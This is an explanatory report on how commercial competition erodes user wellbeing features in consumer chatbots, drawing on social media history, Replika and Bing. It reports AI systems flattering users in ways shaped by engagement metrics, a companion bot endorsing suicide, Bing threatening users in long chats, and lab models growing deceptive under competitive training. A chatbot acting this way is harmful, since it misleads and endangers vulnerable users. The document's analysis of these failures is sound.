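# How competition weakens user wellbeing features in consumer chatbots

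## Wellbeing features and the pressure to weaken them

Consumer chatbots are programs that anyone can talk to in ordinary language through an app or website. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most widely used, and its rivals include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People use them to draft emails, write code and look things up. Many also talk to them about quarrels, low moods and loneliness, and some prefer a companion chatbot, which is designed mainly to be a friend, partner or confidant. Users can easily miss the shift from practical to emotional use. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 people in the United States who relied on general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with work or school tasks. Several had given up therapy because of its cost, and some kept confiding in a chatbot while worrying about its effect on them.

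Companies have tried to limit three dangers to chatbot users: flattery, excessive use, and emotional reliance, which means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that crowds out other people or daily life. A wellbeing feature is any part of a chatbot product meant to protect users from these dangers, whether the company trains it into the model or builds it into the app. Companies sometimes loosen or remove these features. The change is called competitive erosion if the company made it to avoid losing users or revenue to rivals. Outsiders can't easily tell why a private company made a decision, so it is hard to establish that a particular change was competitive erosion.

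### Four kinds of feature

Some of the protection comes from how the model is trained to answer. A company can train it to disagree with users who are wrong, which reduces sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. A user who shares a weak business plan, for example, should hear where it is weak.

Interface features are part of the app around the model. The clearest example is the break reminder. In August 2025, OpenAI began using a small pop-up during long sessions to ask users whether it was a good time for a break. Users could click one button to keep chatting or another to say the reminder had helped. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a picture of the pop-up.

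Access limits control who can use a chatbot, or for how long. An age check can direct a teenager to a more restrictive version, and a time cap ends the session after a set number of minutes. Parental controls are also access limits. ChatGPT has had them since September 2025, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

Launch checks test a model before its public release, and they protect users only if a bad result can stop the launch. In a sycophancy test, staff ask a new model questions that invite flattery and count how often it flatters. Anthropic had such a test in 2022. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported for The New York Times that OpenAI still had none in regular use in April 2025.

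The four differ in how easily people can notice their removal. Users notice when a reminder disappears or an age limit drops. They may sense that a model has become more flattering but can seldom prove it. They cannot tell when a company skips a test, so a company that weakens a launch check risks little anger at the time.

### What the companies count

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, and companies measure it by time spent, messages sent or return visits. Daily active users are the number of different people who use the product on a given day. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time. If 1,000 people try an app on Monday and 400 of them open it again on Tuesday, its next-day retention is 40%. Companies test whether a change affects these measures by running an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares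 what they do.

OpenAI was late to adopt usage metrics. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking usage was controversial inside the company in early 2023, when colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for choosing among model updates.

Each source of revenue gives the company a reason to care how often people use its chatbot. Subscriptions bring in a fixed sum, about $20 a month for the ordinary ChatGPT plan, so an extra hour of chat uses computing power but brings in no more money. The company still needs subscribers to renew, and people renew what they use often. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that as use moves "from novelty to habit" it becomes more persistent,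 and that this predictability strengthens the company's economics.

Advertising ties revenue more tightly to use, because every conversation is a chance to show an ad. It also makes free users, who are the great majority, a source of revenue. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ChatGPT's ads reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after they launched. OpenAI also writes there that users' trust is what it must protect.

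Finally, investors pay for expected growth, and they treat usage as evidence of it. When OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of new funding at a valuation of $852 billion, it reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, and that people spent four times as long in it as in the next largest AI app. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had written that it did not measure success by time spent. Both statements can be true, since a company can promote a number without training its models to raise it. But the announcement shows what OpenAI thought investors wanted to hear, and the company has since filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

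None of these figures distinguishes a product that helps people from one they find hard to stop using. OpenAI treats daily return as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful, and often they must. But a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults gives some reason for doubt. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song concluded from it that digital addiction causes about a third of the time people spend on social media.

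### Two companies and one feature

Consider an example with invented numbers. Companies A and B each have 50 million daily users, and both of their chatbots have the same wellbeing feature, such as a firm limit on flattery. The feature protects one in a thousand daily users from serious harm, but some users find it irritating. If only A drops it, 5 million people move from B to A. If both drop it, nobody has a reason to move.

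| | B keeps the feature | B drops the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the feature** | A 50 million, B 50 million; no added harm | A 45 million, B 55 million; 55,000 people harmed |
| **A drops the feature** | A 55 million, B 45 million; 55,000 people harmed | A 50 million, B 50 million; 100,000 people harmed |

If B keeps the feature, A will have 50 million users by keeping it or 55 million by dropping it. If B drops it, A will have 45 million by keeping it or 50 million by dropping it. Dropping the feature gains A 5 million users either way, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same choice. Both drop the feature and end up with the 50 million users they each started with, but 100,000 people are harmed whom the feature would have protected. If dropping the feature also has downsides for the companies, such as lawsuits or staff unease, both would have done better if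 both had kept it.

This is a collective action problem, because everyone would gain from joint restraint but each expects to gain from breaking it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing at OpenAI, anticipated such a problem for AI safety in general, with companies cutting safety work to release new systems first. The companies in the example above compete for users rather than to release first, but they face the same problem.

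In the economic model in *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), each platform chooses a level of addictiveness *d*, and a consumer then decides which platforms to join and how much attention *a* to give each one. With two platforms, her payoff is *u*(*a*₁, *d*₁) + *u*(*a*₂, *d*₂) − *C*(*a*₁ + *a*₂), where *u* is her benefit from a service, *C* is the cost of her time, and her total attention cannot exceed a limit *A*. Raising *d* lowers *u* at every level of use but raises the value of one more minute. She would therefore rather join the less addictive platform, but once she has joined both, she gives more time to the more addictive one.

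In this model, the effect of competition depends on how scarce the consumer's attention is. When it is scarce, a platform can grow only by taking minutes from its rival, so competition raises addictiveness and leaves her worse off. When attention is plentiful, the result reverses, because a monopolist can make its service very addictive without driving her away, while a platform with rivals has to offer something better to get her to join. If making a service addictive also costs money, the platforms themselves can end up worse off than if all of them had held back. Platforms that charge only a flat price choose no addictiveness at all, which suggests that a chatbot company funded by subscriptions should feel less of this pressure than one funded by ads. However, the consumer in the model sees how addictive a service is before she joins, which probably assumes more knowledge than chatbot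 users have.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a similar pressure in the laboratory by training two small language models on whichever of two messages a simulated audience preferred, in sales, elections and social media. The models got better at winning over the audience, but harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model and fell for the other. The audience consisted of AI personas and the harm was mostly deception, so the experiment supports the general idea that competition can increase harm but provides little evidence about emotional reliance.

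The two-company example holds only if users choose based on short-term appeal, the harm is delayed or hidden, and no rule binds both companies.

The industry's methods pick up short-term appeal most easily. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that training rewards the answer a person likes at the end of a turn and retention goals reward a smooth session, but neither accounts for regret a month later. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, compare this to handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. It is less certain that users favour flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that participants did not prefer a more sycophantic model. If that holds in the market, companies would gain no users by dropping limits on flattery, so competition would give them no reason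 to do it.

Delay matters because people would leave a chatbot that made them miserable on the first day. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that heavier use at the start of the study was associated with lower wellbeing later, but only through continued heavy use. The associations are small (coefficients of −0.02 to −0.03) and do not prove causation. If they do reflect harm, a short A/B test would miss it. Companies can also miss harm because they do not look for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

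The calculation changes without the third condition. If each daily user is worth $10 a year, dropping the feature brings in $50 million. If a regulator has a one-in-five chance each year of catching the company and fining it $200 million, the expected cost is $40 million, so the company still gains by dropping the feature. At a one-in-three chance, the expected cost rises to about $67 million, and the company does better to keep it. Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also gain from being early, avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have made failures expensive. They doubted that these forces were yet strong enough for AI, where both regulators and buyers struggle to judge how risky a system is.

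The penalty has to apply to both companies. If it applies only to A, then A keeps the feature and loses 5 million users to B, where nothing protects them. *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms* (Sasaki and Langbort, 2024) studies this problem for social media and identifies conditions under which a popular platform can enforce strict rules without losing its users. Those conditions depend partly on the size and cohesion of communities and on the quality of contact with friends. A chatbot user who switches leaves no friends behind, so social ties probably do less to keep users from switching.

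Losing users' trust can deter a company from dropping the feature, as a fine would. Suppose A drops the feature and gains its 5 million users, but the news gets out and 8 million of its users leave for B. A ends with 47 million and B with 53 million. By the same arithmetic, a company gains users if it restores the feature after both have dropped it, so each is now better off keeping it whatever its rival does. This depends on users finding out, and B may not tell them. Gabaix and Laibson (2005), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why with the example of a cheap printer that uses expensive ink. A customer who learns about the ink from a rival may keep the printer and buy ink elsewhere, so the rival has paid to inform the customer without winning a sale. By analogy, a user whom B warns about A's flattery might stay with A and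 tell its chatbot to be blunt.

### Telling competition from other causes

The best evidence that competition weakened a wellbeing feature is a document in which someone inside the company gives that reason. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message. Few records mention rivals, a growth target and a safer model so close together. But the message, as reported, does not order anyone to weaken a particular feature, so each later change needs separate evidence linking it to the message. A growth target alone is weaker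 evidence, because a company without rivals would also set one to please its investors.

The timing of a change is mainly useful for ruling out explanations for it. Muppidi reported for The Information, in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*, that Gemini's share of weekly app downloads rose in late November 2025, after Google released Gemini 3. A change that OpenAI announced in October could not have been a response to that rise, though it could have been a response to fears of one. Even when a company weakens a wellbeing feature a week or two after a rival's launch, the timing could be a coincidence, because these companies release something almost constantly.

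A company may also weaken a safeguard for reasons other than competition. It may not have measured the harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released a flattering update that had done well in A/B tests, and its engineers later found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges users liked. The safeguard may have been badly designed and lectured or interrupted people who were in no danger, in which case loosening it corrects a flaw. Or the company may believe that adults should decide for themselves. OpenAI staff argued over this in 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on the company's technology. Some thought the risk to vulnerable people was too great, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI had no mass-market chatbot at the time, so it is hard to dismiss the argument for free choice as a cover for growth.

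These explanations can be true even if competition also played a part. The April 2025 update was a measurement failure, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the model felt off, and OpenAI relied on the usage figures instead. The lack of a test explains why the team had no measurements to support its warning, but not why OpenAI was measuring whether users came back each day.

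Whether the company later restored the feature also matters. A company that removes a protection by mistake should restore it once it sees the mistake, even if it loses some users. If the protection is missing for as long as rivals lack it, competition becomes the likelier cause. It can take a long time to see how a case turns out. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, an agreeable model with devoted users, then restored it after they protested, and later set its final retirement for 13 February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anyone judging the case when the model was restored would have concluded that OpenAI had given way. By the time of the retirement, though, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day, so OpenAI risked losing few users by holding firm.

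## Social media's experience with engagement limits, 2012 to 2026

Social media companies had to decide how hard to push for engagement long before chatbot companies did. They earned most of their money from advertising, which rewarded longer use. They learned what kept people watching and scrolling, added limits when critics objected, and measured their effects. Leaks and lawsuits have since made some of those measurements public.

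### YouTube's move to watch time

YouTube once recommended the videos that attracted the most clicks. Uploaders responded with misleading titles and racy thumbnails, and viewers clicked and then left. In March 2012 YouTube began choosing its suggested videos by watch time, meaning how long people would go on to watch. It did the same for search results later that year. Views immediately fell by 20%, YouTube said in 2021, but total viewing time rose.

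YouTube accepted a drop in its most visible number to correct a bad metric. It also wanted to grow. In its 2012 explanation, the company noted that the average household still watched several hours of television a day and that more viewing would bring its partners more revenue. It took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found.

According to Fortune (2019), YouTube then used metrics such as watch time as goals for most business and technical decisions, including staff pay. Fortune also reported that critics inside and outside the company said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube told Business Insider that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change. The Business Insider article also described YouTube's battle with Facebook for viewers, but YouTube would have wanted that growth even without a rival.

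YouTube later tried to separate time people valued from time they regretted. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings and checks it against real ratings left out of the training. Arab News reported that the engineers wanted to prevent the bad feeling that can follow hours of uninspired viewing.

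Some of YouTube's results suggest that restraint can increase engagement. When it recommended less tabloid-style content, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving those recommendations unchanged. But YouTube's viewer surveys only record what people think of a video at the time, and someone may give five stars to a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube overrides the ratings in such cases. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, doubts that YouTube puts satisfaction ahead of engagement. Outsiders can't easily check, because YouTube weights each signal differently for different viewers.

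### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

At the end of January 2018, Facebook (2018), now Meta, announced that it had cut the time people spent on its site by about 50 million hours a day, mainly by showing fewer viral videos. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted the service to be good for people's wellbeing. On the earnings call, the company put the fall at roughly 5%. That is about two minutes a day for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

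Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook's quality changes had contributed to a fall in daily use in some places, and Computerworld reported that daily users in the United States and Canada had slipped from 185 million to 184 million. The lost time may not have been worth much to the company, though. Business Recorder reported that Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, said that engagement with friends' posts gave Facebook more chances to make money.

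The fall in time spent came before Facebook's better-known change, announced that same January, to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions". Facebook's theory was that talking with friends is better for people than watching passively. Using internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2021 that the ranking gave a like one point, a reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. A post that started an argument could therefore rank above one that many more people liked.

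Facebook's own researchers wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that misinformation and toxic content were especially common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had shifted towards negative posts because those now spread further. Staff proposed removing the part of the formula that boosted posts likely to set off long chains of comments and reshares. Tests on civic and health posts had shown that removing it reduced false content. According to an internal account of a 2020 meeting, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change widely if it meant a material loss of interactions.

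Competition only partly explains this case. The documents also show that people inside Facebook worried about users commenting and posting less during 2017, and a company without rivals might have worried too. The case is better evidence of how a wellbeing goal can turn into an engagement target once engineers have to measure it.

### What happened to the limits

Facebook also owned Instagram, which in 2019 began hiding the number of likes on other people's posts, first in Canada and then in several more countries. Teenagers had told the company that like counts made them anxious. Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2021 that the test, known internally as Project Daisy, did not change overall measures of wellbeing. Executives still argued that launching it would look good to parents and the press. In May 2021 Instagram gave users the option to hide like counts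 but left them visible by default. Because the test found little benefit, that decision is hard to call competitive erosion.

Instagram's daily time limit, introduced in 2018, is a less clear case. It was a reminder that users could set for themselves and dismiss. In February 2022, Lomas reported for TechCrunch that Instagram had raised the shortest available limit from 10 or 15 minutes to 30. Instagram prompted users with lower limits to choose a new one, but they could keep the old one.

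Earlier that month, Meta had reported the first quarterly fall in Facebook's daily users, and Zuckerberg had spoken of strong competition from TikTok, the short-video app. Meta said the daily limit no longer needed the low settings because it had introduced a separate reminder, "Take a Break", which could appear after 10, 20 or 30 minutes of continuous use. But someone who opened Instagram 12 times a day for five minutes each time would use it for an hour without ever seeing the reminder, so for them it was a poor substitute for a low daily limit. Competition is a plausible cause of the change, but no published internal message gives it as the reason.

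Instagram launched its "Take a Break" reminder in December 2021, the day before its head, Adam Mosseri, testified to the US Senate about teenagers' safety. Instagram reported that more than 90% of the teenagers who turned the reminder on in early tests kept it on. That figure covers only teenagers who chose the reminder, and it doesn't show whether they used Instagram less. "Take a Break" remained optional, although the app encouraged teenagers to try it. In 2024 Instagram turned on a reminder by default for teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day, but they could dismiss it and keep using the app.

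TikTok had gone further in March 2023 by giving every user under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day. Teenagers who reached it could continue by entering a passcode themselves. In October 2024, NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported internal figures from passages that Kentucky's lawyers had failed to redact properly in a lawsuit against the company. Average use among teenagers had fallen 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, which was still well above the limit.

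The same filing quoted a TikTok project manager as saying that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent". The company had judged the tool partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. TikTok answered that the complaint relied on misleading quotations and outdated documents taken out of context, but the usage figures are still hard to dismiss. A review that counted only deleted features would miss this case, because TikTok kept the protection even though it did very little.

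Limits can work better when people want them and can't dismiss them instantly. In the 2020 experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, some participants could use a phone app to set daily limits for particular apps, and many had to wait before they could override a limit. Access to the tool reduced their use of the social media and other apps in the study by about 16%. Those participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use, so teenagers who never asked for a limit might well respond less.

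### Fewer notifications and more use

Facebook also found that sending fewer notifications can eventually raise engagement. *Notifications: why less is more*, a 2022 post by Meta's data scientists, describes an experiment in which some users received far fewer notifications, limited to those each person was most likely to care about. These users opened Facebook less at first, but the loss shrank over the following months. About a year later, they were using the app more than people who had received the usual number, and they were also more satisfied. One likely explanation is that people learn to ignore an app that sends them unimportant notifications.

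An A/B test lasting a few weeks would have led Facebook to drop the idea, so the result matters for any company that sets short deadlines for growth. OpenAI's "Code Orange" in October 2025 came with a growth target due at the end of that year, much too soon for a benefit of this kind to appear.

But the experiment doesn't show that every protection eventually benefits the company that adds it. Irrelevant notifications annoy people, so removing them improves the product in a way users notice, but a teenager who enjoys scrolling at two in the morning may never come to prefer an app that stops her.

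### The trials and settlements of 2026

Until 2026 the companies could mostly decide for themselves how strong a limit should be. On March 25 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported the verdict, which came a day after another in New Mexico. In June a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) described the verdict as holding the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive. NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed.

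A $6 million award is small for companies of this size, but thousands of similar cases are pending. If 3,000 of them ended in the same award, the total would be $18 billion.

A larger trial began in Oakland, California, on August 18. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the danger. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Mosseri had begun defending the company's record on the witness stand when Meta settled with 47 states on August 26. The jury never decided the case. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) noted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

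The settlement made several of the weak features much stronger. Under the terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also hide like counts from them, and an independent auditor checks that it complies. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) adds that teenagers will see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and that most of the terms last for ten years. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) pointed out that these limits are now legally binding. Meta can therefore no longer loosen them whenever growth slows.

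The settlement also addresses the problem that the two companies faced in the earlier example. Meta wrote that when teenagers meet a restriction on one app, "they simply move to another". It gave no figures, and it has an interest in its rivals facing the same rules. The terms therefore encourage platforms to adopt limits together. According to California's attorney general, Meta's daily limit will drop to one hour and its night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if other platforms accept similar terms. Meta will also pay the states about $5.3 billion more if YouTube and TikTok adopt the main limits and each pay a matching sum.

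*A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. Keller worries about how such private deals affect competition, privacy and free expression. TikTok settled with Alabama a month later, on terms Keller considers weaker than Meta's. Alabama receives $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. States therefore have a financial reason to spread TikTok's weaker terms as well as Meta's stronger ones. In late November, *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) reported researchers' view that Meta's limits would be effective only if those three services joined.

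It is also unclear how much the money will deter anyone. Even the full $17 billion, paid over ten years, comes to less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. An expert quoted in WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* called it "hardly a body blow". The time limits may cost Meta more than the payments, since teenagers will see fewer ads if they spend less time on Instagram. New Mexico has also won a $25 billion judgment against Meta, but that was a data-privacy case, so it gives little indication of what companies might have to pay for addictive design.

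### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Chatbot companies face much the same problem with metrics as social media companies. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time and then to predicted satisfaction. Each change fixed a fault in the previous metric, but regret remained hard to detect. Chatbot companies also start with what they can measure quickly, such as return visits and the answers people like. A user's approval of a flattering reply, like a viewer's five-star rating of a flat-Earth video, is a real sign of satisfaction but a poor guide to whether the person was well served.

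Optional limits are probably weak in chatbots too. A reminder that a user can dismiss with one tap leaves the decision with someone who has already decided to continue, whether she is watching videos or chatting. Judging by TikTok's figures, making the limit a default barely helps if the user has the passcode. A chatbot company that announces a break reminder should publish how much it changes long sessions, because offering the feature is little evidence that it works.

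A chatbot company that sells subscriptions has a financial reason to discourage its heaviest users, which Instagram never had, because a subscriber's extra messages add to the company's costs but not to its revenue. If a reply costs one cent, someone who sends 100 messages a day costs the company $30 a month, more than a $20 subscription brings in. This reason weakens as computing gets cheaper, and advertising in chatbots gives companies a reason to encourage heavier use.

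Some of the remedies used for social media feeds are hard to copy in chatbots. Meta's settlement exempts direct messages from the time limit and the night block so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. A chatbot consists entirely of messages, and users of a companion chatbot may see it as a friend. Ending a conversation while someone is describing a crisis could also do much more harm than cutting off a feed in the middle of a video. Hiding like counts has no equivalent in a chatbot, where there are no other users to compare oneself with.

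A chatbot company has more direct control than a social media company because it trains the model that writes every reply, whereas a social media company selects from what other people have posted. It can train the model to disagree, to suggest calling a friend or to let a conversation end, and these protections don't depend on a user obeying a timer. They are also harder for outsiders to monitor. Researchers could watch political parties turn negative on Facebook because the posts were public, but chatbot conversations are private, so a user can't see whether the model has also become slightly more flattering in millions of other conversations.

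## Companion apps and early chatbots, 2020 to 2024

OpenAI staff were arguing about users' emotional reliance on chatbots in 2020, two years before the company released ChatGPT. That year OpenAI let other companies build on its language model, including the maker of Replika, an app in which people create an AI friend and talk to it. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual conversations were common.

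Replika's popularity grew during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at it more closely. When Replika started charging for erotic messages, some users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. According to Scientific American, many Replika users praised the app for making them feel less alone, but when one asked whether killing themselves would be a good thing, it replied "it would, yes". Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's own model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave detailed, disturbing guidance.

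Krueger sided with the staff who thought it was too risky to let Replika use the model. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". Being strict probably did OpenAI little harm, since it had no chatbot users of its own to lose. The ban didn't do much for Replika's users, because Replika carried on without OpenAI and was still selling erotic roleplay in early 2023.

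### Replika removes erotic roleplay

Replika's subscription, which cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, included erotic roleplay, in which the companion flirted and exchanged sexual messages with the user. Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when the company removed the feature.

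On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. It gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. Replika tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic roleplay for all users worldwide. Companions that used to return a user's advances now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

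On March 24 Replika's parent company, Luka, let people who had joined before February 1 go back to their old companions, including erotic roleplay. Some of these users wanted their money back. Reddit posts mentioning refunds had risen from 3 in the month before Luka removed the feature to 321 in the month after. Luka therefore probably had revenue in mind, but there is little sign that it was responding to a competitor. A company worried about losing new customers to rivals would have restored the feature for them too.

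Restoring the feature may also have corrected a safeguard applied to the wrong users, since the Italian authority had complained about minors and Replika had removed it for adults. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025 after a long investigation and that the app remains banned there.

### Grief after a companion changes

The reaction was less surprising given how close some users felt to the app. De Freitas and colleagues asked 101 Replika users to rate their relationships, and on average they felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing various things, using a 100-point scale. Replika scored 64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Both groups came from online communities of Replika users, so casual users may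 feel much less attached.

The researchers then analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, which was still less than 1% of the total. The share of negative posts didn't rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the time of year or a general dislike of updates probably didn't cause the increase.

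A larger study by De Freitas and his colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared Replika with ChatGPT. Boles reported its results in September 2026. The researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after Replika's update and the August 2025 launch of GPT-5, when OpenAI withdrew the warmer GPT-4o. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

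The size of the rise in negative Replika posts depends on how researchers count. The daily figures in the 2024 paper imply that about 25% of posts were negative before the change, compared with 13% in the other analysis. The share afterwards is about 38% in both analyses. Neither can show how many people became ill, because a post containing the word "depressed" is not a diagnosis. De Freitas also expects Reddit posters to react more strongly than the average user.

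An experiment in the 2024 paper tested Luka's remedy. The researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that made their companion cold and uninterested in them. When the company offered no way back, average mourning was 51 out of 100, compared with 8 when the companion hadn't changed. It was 39 when the company let users return to the old version. In a separate experiment, mourning rose slightly, from 14 to 21, even when the imagined update only made the companion better at understanding language.

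Offering users the old version of a companion eases their grief without ending it, and gives companies a humane reason to reverse a change. But if the old version was harmful, restoring it also removes the protection the change provided. Companies could instead prepare users for a companion's end. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that no platform had deliberately designed for this, and they expect such losses to become more common as regulators demand protections for vulnerable users. Limits are least disruptive when set before people become attached, which is also when a young company is most eager to grow.

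### Bing's turn limits

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built with OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. At first users could talk to it for as long as they liked. In long conversations it made threats, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge: Learning from our first week* traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, or copy the tone of the person provoking it. Microsoft also wrote that it hadn't fully foreseen people using the chatbot for "social entertainment", and called this an example of a new technology finding its market. It thanked users who had tested the limits, including a few who had chatted for two hours.

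Microsoft capped Bing chat conversations at five turns, each consisting of one question and one reply. In *The new Bing & Edge: Updates to Chat*, it said that long sessions confused the model, that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft raised the limits eight times in the next three and a half months.

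| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in early February | No limit | No limit |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| About February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| March 4 | 8 | 100 |
| March 7 | 8 | 120 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| March 25 | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft's first reason for raising Bing's chat limits was that many users had asked for longer chats. It gave this reason in *The new Bing and Edge: Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, where it also promised to bring longer chats back "responsibly". Endicott reported a social media backlash against the cap in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. On February 24 Microsoft also stopped counting ordinary searches towards the daily total, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest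 update* (2023).

By March, Microsoft was giving a technical reason for raising the limit. When the limit rose to ten turns, vice-president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that engineers' steady progress on quality had given the company the confidence to go further, Digital Trends reported in *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). According to gHacks in *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, one fix was to tag the text so that the model could distinguish its own answers from search results and the user's questions.

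Microsoft capped the length of Bing chats to stop the model from misbehaving, so the cap wasn't quite a wellbeing feature. *The new Bing* (2023), the company's responsible AI document, listed it under "limiting conversational drift". The cap also limited two-hour chats, but Microsoft never defended it on those grounds. Once engineers had made long conversations more stable, the company had no stated reason to keep the limit low. By June, a session could run to twice the length at which the model had begun to misbehave in February.

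Users' complaints and the technical repairs are enough to explain why Microsoft raised Bing's chat limits. Microsoft was also trying to win users from Google, which may have made it more responsive to complaints. When the limit reached 30 turns per chat, Neowin wrote in *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) that Bing's chatbot was gaining features much faster than Google's Bard. But Microsoft's announcements don't mention Google as a reason for longer chats.

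### Chai's engagement experiment

While Microsoft was adjusting its cap, Chai Research was working out how to make conversations longer. Chai runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes the method in unusual detail.

The researchers started with GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to rank thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so they inferred which replies were engaging from what users did.

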